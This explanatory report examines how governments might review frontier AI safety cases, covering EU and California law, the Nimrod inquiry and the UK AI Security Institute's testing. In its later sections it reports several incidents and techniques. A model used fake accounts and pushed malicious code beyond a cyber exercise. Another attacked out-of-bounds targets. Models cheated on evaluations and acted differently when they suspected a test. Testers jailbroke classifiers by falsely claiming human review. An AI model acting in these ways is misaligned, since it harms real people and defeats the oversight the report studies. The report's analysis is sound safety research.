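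If submission is compulsory but officials have no veto, the launch can still go ahead. Officials do, however, receive every developer's safety case, including the weak ones. They can check whether other companies tested only in English and write guidance for all of them. They also have a dated record of what the developer knew. If someone later used the model to help make a weapon, a court could consult that record to decide whether the company had been negligent. Buhl and colleagues suggest this use of safety cases.

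Under approval, the regulator can delay the launch because the developer hasn't shown that the model refuses dangerous questions in Turkish. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the model answers them. The launch waits four weeks, or the regulator allows a narrower release in the meantime.

Approval also delays the launch if the reviewer hasn't finished in time, whereas under either of the other arrangements the model is released on schedule. The delay protects the public from flaws that nobody has found yet, but it also holds back sound models. A regulator that expects to be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay has a reason to be slow.

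If nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case, as the institute's researchers thought in February 2025, a regulator would also have to choose between approving nothing and endorsing an argument it knew to be incomplete. For sufficiently advanced systems, Buhl and colleagues accept the first outcome and say developers should not deploy them until an adequate safety case is possible. That position is coherent, but it amounts to a ban of unknown length, and a government that adopted it would need to say so openly.

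### The European Union's model reports

Two laws outside Britain already require developers to disclose some of what a safety case would contain. The stricter is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning very large-scale harms. Developers can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Signing the code is optional, and a signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond current industry practice.

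The Model Report that signatories write for each model has much in common with a safety case. The developer explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, states its safety margins and lists the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. It supplies all relevant evaluation results and describes how it ran and scored the tests, the limits of its safeguards and how it decided to proceed. The code does not prescribe a hierarchy that ties each claim to its evidence, so a reader may have to reconstruct parts of the argument. The developer also chooses and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

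The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the invented case, all five would be in English. If half the test requests had been in other languages, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, so an attentive official would have good reason to ask for more samples, which the developer must then provide.

The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer may redact only what national security law requires it to, so an American company could withhold passages that American law forbids it to share, but it could not withhold passages just because they are embarrassing or commercially valuable. But officials must protect trade secrets, including source code, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. They may also request only data that is "strictly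 necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

Review under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is not approval, because the developer's report is due by the day the model reaches the market, which leaves officials no guaranteed time to read it first. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version contains the developer's justification but can omit the detailed test results, so officials may wait three weeks for the evidence behind a conclusion they have already read. Developers must later update the report if something seriously undermines the justification, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models.

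The Commission can still act after a launch. Its powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request safeguards, but only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, so the Commission bears the burden of proof for that request. Before making a request, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding.

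The Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The fines apply to developers that ignore a request for documents, supply misleading information or refuse a measure the Commission has requested. When the Commission evaluates a model itself, a 2026 regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, allows it to demand as much access as the developer's employees have and to require the developer to switch off logging of its tests. The British institute has only been able to suggest that companies not log its tests.

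So the EU goes further than the interim step that Buhl and colleagues describe, but it does not require approval. The developer decides whether to launch, and the Commission has to act to reverse that decision. Reversal would work fairly well for the invented flaw if the company runs the model on its own servers, since the company could add a filter or suspend the service, but a recall would come too late if the company has published the weights.

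On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, had found the supervisors very cooperative until then and took the requests as a sign that the preparation period was over.

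### California's summaries

California adopted a lighter law in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They disclose risk assessments both publicly and confidentially.

When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger security or public safety. It must describe the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the missing text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that text to the state.

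The confidential part concerns models that a company uses internally, which outsiders might otherwise never hear about. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. The state's public records law does not apply to the summaries, so a Californian official doesn't have to work through exemptions one by one, as a British official would under the Freedom of Information Act. Confidentiality was part of a compromise. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, changes to the bill replaced public disclosure of these assessments with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

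California's law requires the office to review reports of serious incidents. The office must also protect the internal-use summaries, but the text does not appear to require it to read them. No one can use the law to block a release. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine would be 3 per cent.

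The English-only tests could easily go unchallenged under this system. The company would publish the accurate 99 per cent figure, and a reader of the summary might never learn which languages it covers. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that are reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. The rule on frameworks could be more effective. If the company's framework had promised to test safeguards in every language it offers, launching without those tests would break the law. But the company writes the framework, so it has a reason to keep its promises vague.

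California's law is closer than the EU's to what Buhl and colleagues had in mind on powers, but the EU's is closer on content. Neither law requires a safety case by name.

### Does a silent reviewer endorse the model?

Suppose the developer with the English-only tests truthfully announces that it shared its safety case with the AI Security Institute before launch. Many customers would conclude that government experts had looked at the model and found nothing wrong, when the institute had advised a delay. Because the institute promised confidentiality, it would say nothing, and its silence would seem to confirm their belief.

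The institute's disclaimers only partly answer this concern. A journalist who looked them up would learn that the institute never endorses a model. But most people who read a product announcement won't search for a government post from 2024, and nobody can tell from a general disclaimer whether the reviewers liked a particular model or warned about it.

An agreement between the institute and the developer could require any public mention of the review to state that the institute does not approve models. It could also let the institute correct a false account of its advice without revealing what was in the safety case. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a similar precaution for developers, who include available reports from outside evaluators "without implicit endorsement" of those reports. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. California's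 ban on misleading statements might also apply to a company that implied it had received an approval when it had not.

Approval wouldn't remove the problem, because it would make the implied endorsement explicit. A regulator that approves a bad safety case misleads the public more than a silent reviewer does. The objection is a good reason to control what companies may say about a review, but a weak reason not to hold one, since the developer in the example would otherwise have launched without any warning.

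### Does review without power change anything?

Reading a safety case can be useful even if the developer ignores advice it dislikes, because companies often haven't noticed a problem. The developer in the example did not want its model to help anyone who asked in Turkish how to make a biological weapon. It would probably block a narrow set of questions for a month as soon as it heard about the gap, since the block would do it little harm.

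The sceptic has a better case when a flaw needs a major fix. If the only fix were to retrain the model for four months while a rival launched next week, the company would have a strong motive to find the reviewer's argument unconvincing. Advice alone is likely to work for flaws that need minor fixes but fail for those that need major ones, which may be the most dangerous.

Review also informs the government, whatever the developer does. Reading safety cases helps officials write laws about them. Buhl and colleagues therefore recommend that governments consider provisional bodies that mainly give advice at first and take on decision-making powers once they have built up expertise. Such bodies might never gain those powers, however, and Britain's promised law has lapsed. Some British proposals would give the decisions to a regulator separate from the institute, and the institute could continue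 to advise.

Legal powers can also affect a review when nobody uses them. A developer knows it could face a fine for not answering a question from the EU's AI Office, but not for ignoring one from the institute. The AI Office sent its first requests only in August 2026, so it is too early to say whether the threat of a fine makes developers more careful before a launch or only more careful about what they write.

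A government could give its advice some weight, without having a veto, by requiring developers to explain how they used it. In the EU's Model Report, a signatory must state whether input from outsiders, who can include governments, informed its decision to proceed. A developer that consulted the British institute and launched anyway might therefore have to explain to EU officials what part, if any, the institute's advice played.

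## Could government reviewers judge a safety case well?

The institute's staff could probably check the test results in a safety case as well as anyone outside the company that wrote it. Judging the whole argument is harder because hardly anyone has practice doing that for AI, and because the newest models often recognize that they may be in a test, which makes good results less informative. Reviewers have also misjudged machines that engineers understood far better than they understand AI.

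### What the job requires

Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI describe two checks. The reviewer asks whether the lower-level claims, if true, would establish that the system is safe enough, and then whether the evidence supports each claim. For the second check, they want the reviewer to repeat some of the developer's tests. A good review body would understand both frontier AI and risk assessment, and would have time to read in depth, access to the model and the power to demand information.

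The institute has no such power, and few people know both how to test AI models and how to assess safety in other industries. Someone who can tell a thorough jailbreak test from a weak one has probably never assessed a chemical plant. More independent reviewers can also have less expertise. Inside a company, an ethics board is more independent than the safety team, but its members may have less time and less hands-on experience with the models. A government has a similar problem, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers. Buhl and colleagues expect that a government may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract them.

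### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire during a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

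Between 2001 and 2005, the defence company BAE Systems prepared the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case and a Ministry of Defence team prepared the third, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

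The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave thought it was undermined by a widespread assumption among the people involved that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

That record was weaker evidence than it looked. The review traced the accident to design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989, so by 2001 the aircraft had flown with all three for only about twelve years. Even if the flaws had given the fleet a 5 per cent chance of a fatal fire every year, it would have had about a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of going twelve years without one.

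Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the ministry accepted BAE's work with little challenge. It quotes the review's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ promised to learn from the report, according to statements printed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for the ministry's mistakes.

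The ministry had most of what the AI institute lacks. It owned the aircraft, could inspect them and could have grounded them. Access and legal powers would therefore not be enough to make the institute a good reviewer. The ministry had also written part of the safety case it was meant to question. The institute could face a milder version of this problem if a developer submitted a case based on the cyber template, because the institute helped to write the template and might be slow to doubt its assumptions.

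A new AI model may have abilities that none of the earlier ones had, much as the Nimrod had a flaw in 2001 that it did not have in 1988. Developers would overlook this if they argued that a new model was "safe anyway" because of years of releases without a catastrophe.

### Do safety cases work?

According to Buhl and colleagues, a core lesson from other industries is that safety cases need capable reviewers, because errors and confirmation bias can otherwise distort them. Safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept whatever supports an existing belief. Their writers set out to collect support for the conclusion that the system is safe, and a reviewer who starts at the top of the document reads that conclusion before any of the evidence.

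Empirical evidence on safety cases is scarce partly because major accidents are rare. If safety cases cut a plant's rate of major accidents from one in 50 years to one in 100, researchers would have to follow many plants for decades to detect the change. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether safety cases caused it, because companies that write good ones probably differ from others in many ways.

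By 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one standard notation, according to figures cited by Feakins, but such wide use is little evidence of how many accidents the documents prevented. It would be easier to test reviewers by planting known errors in a safety case and counting how many they find. The institute could try this on its own staff, using a safety case for an invented model, before relying on their judgment of a real one.

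### The institute's capacity

AISI already tests many models. It says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. In late 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Reading safety cases would add to that work, but staffing is probably not the main obstacle. If 15 cases arrived each year and three people spent a month on each, reading them would take fewer than four full-time staff. Repeating the tests would take much more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of development and soaring computing costs were straining evaluators as models became harder to measure.

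The institute has advantages over a private auditor. It has tested models from several companies, so it can notice when one developer's tests are weaker than another's. It can also draw on the government's unpublished knowledge of attack methods. The National Cyber Security Centre has already helped the institute make its own testing safer.

The institute needed that help because repeating dangerous tests is risky. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

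The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations. If a developer had submitted a safety case that August, the institute could not have repeated the most dangerous cyber tests in it.

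### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who work on safety at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the method behind it. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. The York researchers argue that AI researchers write mainly about the decision to release a finished model, and so treat a model as safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is only one step among many.

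They also criticise the institute's cyber template, in which one claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. They object to a proposal by Hilton and colleagues at the institute to write separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They read the same paper as implying that arguments from a company's safety culture matter only for less capable systems, but think the most capable systems may need a careful organisation more.

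The case study starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It then considers two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developer's, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the developer has to show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards.

For the weapons hazard, the analysis goes roughly like this:

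1. The model can help with weapons because its training data covers relevant topics, and there is too much data to remove all of them.
2. The developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but some still get through.
3. It adds a second kind of training, in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including side effects. Training on human feedback can, for instance, make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

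A government reviewer would find this useful because it identifies who accepted which risk and at what stage. It would also require records from long before release, which a company is unlikely to reconstruct accurately in the two weeks before it. However, the York researchers took their evidence from published research, not from one real model, so their case study shows how a safety case could be structured but not how strong an actual one could be.

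The comparison with aircraft has limits too. Engineers can often work out from a design how an engine will behave. Buhl and colleagues point out that even developers don't understand frontier models this well, so sound decisions during training provide less assurance than sound decisions in engine design, and developers have to rely more on tests. The York researchers accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for frontier AI.

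The York paper may also be slightly too critical of the earlier work, since Buhl and colleagues had already advised developers to start a safety case early and keep it up to date. The paper acknowledges this advice but finds the discussion too brief, which is fair because most of the worked examples concern a finished model.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from similar worries. According to the York researchers, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence about risk. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case consists largely of such evidence, gathered throughout development. The dispute is partly about terminology, but it matters to a reviewer because a developer that sets out to report risks is more likely to volunteer bad news than one that sets out to prove safety.

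### When the model suspects a test

On 2 December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a post on its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the post, says that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

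A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or may behave the same way regardless. Anthropic's researchers tried to measure something closer to what a reviewer needs by looking inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. They found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the forum post that reports these figures, criticises the company for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

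An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. A reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would sabotage its users' work. If a saboteur did not suspect a test, it would give itself away in nine runs out of ten, so one clean run would cut the reviewer's estimate to about 2 per cent. If it did suspect a test, it would give itself away in only one run out of twenty, so a clean run would lower the estimate only to about 19 per cent.

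Evaluators have already had to discount their own results for this reason. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found nothing seriously wrong with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. But the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo didn't think it had learned much about the model's alignment, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. In AISI's tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

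After the July incident, Anthropic and the institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better in similar tests. According to XenoSpectrum, the two possible explanations were improved training and the models' awareness of being evaluated. In a safety case, the developer would naturally offer the first explanation, and a reviewer would need some way to distinguish it from the second.

Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model seems to think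 it is in a simulation. A developer that dismissed a bad result because "the model knew it was a test" would therefore need to support that claim separately.

Cheating can instead inflate the results of a capability test, because a model that exploits a flaw in the task may appear to have an ability it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In an inability argument, this is the safer mistake because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, but a reviewer can only detect it by reading the transcripts.

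More realistic tests help. In 2025 the institute simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company and found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in the standard tool the simulation was based on. But developers keep releasing models that are better at noticing tests, so a simulation that works now may not convince later models.

### Practice, outside reviewers and counter-cases

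The provisional advisory bodies that Buhl and colleagues suggest would give reviewers practice before anyone depends on their decisions. But practice improves judgment only if people find out when they were wrong. If nobody checks reviewers' advice against what happens, they may become more confident without becoming more accurate. The paper also recommends that when a safety case estimates how often a model will refuse harmful requests, the developer should track the actual rate after release. If developers sent those figures to the institute, its reviewers could check their own predictions within months.

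Governments could also ask outside organisations to supply evidence, advise on a single question, such as whether a biology test is sound, or review the whole safety case. This would reduce a small institute's workload and add expertise it lacks, but outsiders often have too little information. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, the evaluator METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, partly from past trends and "a small amount" of extra information from Anthropic, that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks.

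Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Its strongest example is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which began well before there was a final version of a model for outsiders to test. Apollo has an interest in the answer because it wants to do this work itself, but its point about timing still holds and fits the York researchers' demand for evidence from the whole of development. But evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to share its assumptions, and even QinetiQ, which was formally independent of BAE, failed to ask the right questions.

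A third party could instead be paid to argue that the system is dangerous. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a regulator receive such an argument, called a "risk case", alongside the developer's safety case. Buhl and colleagues endorse the idea as a way to reduce confirmation bias. The York researchers object that authorities in safety engineering, including the Ministry of Defence, have considered risk cases and rejected them. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. If so, the rejection is weaker evidence against using the two together.

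A counter-case would still have practical problems. Its author would need nearly the same access as the developer's staff, which would double the number of people who read the most sensitive material. A weak counter-case could also make a poor safety case look good. The institute could limit both problems by commissioning a counter-case only for the claim that the rest of the argument most depends on. For Mythos 5.2, that might be the claim that the model behaves as well in use as it did under test, and the author would first request the 4 per cent of runs in which the model had not considered whether it was being evaluated.

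## What have developers shared with the institute?

No developer is publicly known to have given the institute a document called a safety case. Developers have let it test many of their models before release, and since 2025 at least two have shown it how their safeguards work in far more detail than any customer sees. There are also some written arguments about risk, mostly from Anthropic, but the outside organisation known to have reviewed them is METR, not the institute.

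### Access to models

In its first year the institute evaluated 16 models, an unknown number of them before release. According to Ilott and Leung, a test could be hundreds of questions put to the model automatically, a session in which specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model, or an experiment comparing people who worked with and without it. The institute could not publish all of its results because they often contained sensitive material.

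The institute ran its first two individually published pre-release tests jointly with the US AI Safety Institute in late 2024. NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, had said it would work closely with the UK institute when giving Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. The table lists the main tests of named models from these two companies. Most of the entries come from the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

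| Published | Models | What the institute disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | A test before release, with the US institute |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | A test before release, with the US institute |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Tests for misalignment, using a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) and GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Tests of hacking ability |
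| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | A test before release, with its cyber classifiers off |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Tests of hacking ability, with cyber safeguards off |

One of the tests on the institute's list compared the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute could do this without a developer's help because anyone can download the two models' weights.

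The two most recent entries in the table show unusually deep access. Classifiers are separate AI systems that block forbidden requests and answers. Ordinary customers can't switch them off, so OpenAI presumably arranged for the institute to test the models without them. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when asked only to complete a simulated cyber exercise, attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

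The public learned of this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the model's release. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the December tests, in which the models faced a simulated company network with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The institute warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on.

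These tests could supply evidence for a safety case, or against one, but they don't reveal whether OpenAI had predicted the result.

### The American request to wait

Anthropic refused to submit Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American developers, according to ITPro. It emerged later that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Politico. The request offered another explanation for Anthropic's refusal, which had at first seemed to be the company's own decision.

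The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. An unnamed American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither company would comment, but when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to widen access to foreign partners.

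The official's account is hard to reconcile with the fact that the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September. Either American testers had finished with the model first, or the policy was newer than the official suggested. According to Kelly, the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

The Telegraph reported that the US government dropped the request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary of that report published in the Straits Times, adds that the White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. Most of what is publicly known about the episode therefore comes from unnamed officials. It is unclear whether the request covered documents as well as models. If it covered documents, a developer willing to send the institute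 a safety case in September would have had to wait or go against its own government's request.

### Access to safeguards

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a post describing what it had given the British institute and its American counterpart, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two posts are the most detailed public account of what developers share.

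Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mainly concerns the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and stop jailbreaks. Anthropic gave government testers early versions of the classifiers before deploying them. It also gave them several versions of the underlying models, from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. The testers could see the classifiers' scores for each attempt, so unlike ordinary attackers, they could tell which failed attempts had come close.

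The testers got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many forbidden requests. Anthropic responded to the jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards, because fixing only that attack would have left similar attacks open.

OpenAI gave the institute comparable access for work on biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists, as part of this access, unpublished prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. The institute could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for dangerous use. OpenAI turned off its system for banning accounts so the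 testers could keep attacking.

Teams from OpenAI and the institute met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its product or retrain its classifiers. Late in the work, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI argues that it would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

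That argument could go straight into a safety case, and the institute was well placed to check the first half, which concerns how many warnings an attack sets off. The second half depends on how quickly OpenAI's staff respond to warnings and whether a banned attacker can open another account. A full safety case would need evidence on both.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which vulnerabilities to describe. NIST, which houses CAISI, confirms that the work led to concrete security improvements. The institute welcomed both posts, but neither government body had an obvious reason to play down its own success. The public doesn't know how many reported weaknesses were still unfixed when the products went on sale.

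### The documents that came with the safeguards

Anthropic also lists written material: details of its safeguard design, known vulnerabilities, precise rules on prohibited requests, and "safeguards reports", which it does not describe further. These reports are the closest thing to a safety case that a developer is publicly known to have given to government testers.

The safeguards reports that Anthropic mentions sharing may have been very close to safety cases. Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework that applied at the time, staff used a Safeguards Report to set out how the company's protections met the standard required for a model. If Anthropic shared reports of this kind, the institute has read at least part of a written safety argument. But Anthropic's post uses the term in lower case, in a list of things that helped testers choose what to attack, so it could equally refer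 to technical notes. Anthropic also describes the recipients only as "trusted government red-teamers", so it is unclear whether the British and American teams received the same documents.

On 29 May 2025, the institute published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. It has not said whether either company used the example.

The institute's access to safeguards widened in 2026. In July it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to track what models do inside the company. These tests matter for models that a company never releases, such as the research agent in the institute's debate sketch. The institute's summary does not name the companies.

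Microsoft signed agreements with the British institute and CAISI in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions tests of the company's frontier models and assessments of their safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* also describes research on how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations, but does not mention safety cases or written risk assessments. The institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

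### What became of the promises to write safety cases

Google DeepMind kept the term "safety case" in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model that has reached one of the company's dangerous-capability thresholds can go on general release only after an internal governance body has judged its safety case adequate. Under the framework, the company also aims to tell government authorities about any model that poses a serious risk it has not reduced. The institute could receive information this way, but only if the company decides there is an emergency. There appears to be no public record of whether anyone outside Google has read one of these safety cases.

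Anthropic's "affirmative case" seems to have become what the company now calls a risk report. In October 2025 it published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on the danger that its models might sabotage people's work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the report as practice for duties that the company's framework might later impose. By 2026 a new version of the framework was in force, and Anthropic was publishing risk reports to carry it out.

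The pilot report has most of the parts of a safety case. It covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and future models that are similar enough. It concludes that the risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe is very low, though not negligible. It divides this risk into nine pathways, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and argues that each contributes little. Three broader claims support the argument: that Opus 4 is unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it can't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it probably has no stable dangerous goals.

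It is still narrower than a full safety case for either model, since it does not cover misuse, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It also came out after both models were in use, so it could not have informed the decision to release them.

OpenAI had not promised a safety case by August 2024 in the way the other two had. Its known disclosures to outsiders are answers to questions and access to systems. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5, for example, it completed a checklist of assumptions METR wanted to rely on.

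### How METR read the pilot report

METR's review of the pilot is the best public example of a confidential review of a safety argument. It began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent a draft to a small team at METR, and lasted almost ten weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team received redacted and unredacted versions of the report, an internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. The METR team could also ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel.

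METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. A model that loses reward whenever it writes down a bad intention may learn to leave the intention out and act on it anyway. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

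Tests of the finished model might never have revealed this. It emerged because an outsider knew which assumption the argument depended on and asked a second time. The institute could ask the same question about a safety case, but Anthropic would be just as free not to answer.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but found some of the reasoning overconfident. It thought that Anthropic's tests could miss a model that acted on bad aims by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning down, and that a model's awareness of being tested could distort the results more than Anthropic allowed. It also criticised the report for not making clear which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. A developer that lays out its argument as a hierarchy of claims has to make this clear, which is a practical reason to prefer a proper safety case to a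 report in ordinary prose.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. Anthropic dealt with many of these before publication, so the published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor problems, some of them new.

For its review, METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation, but it had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power the company had effectively used for Opus 4 than for earlier models.

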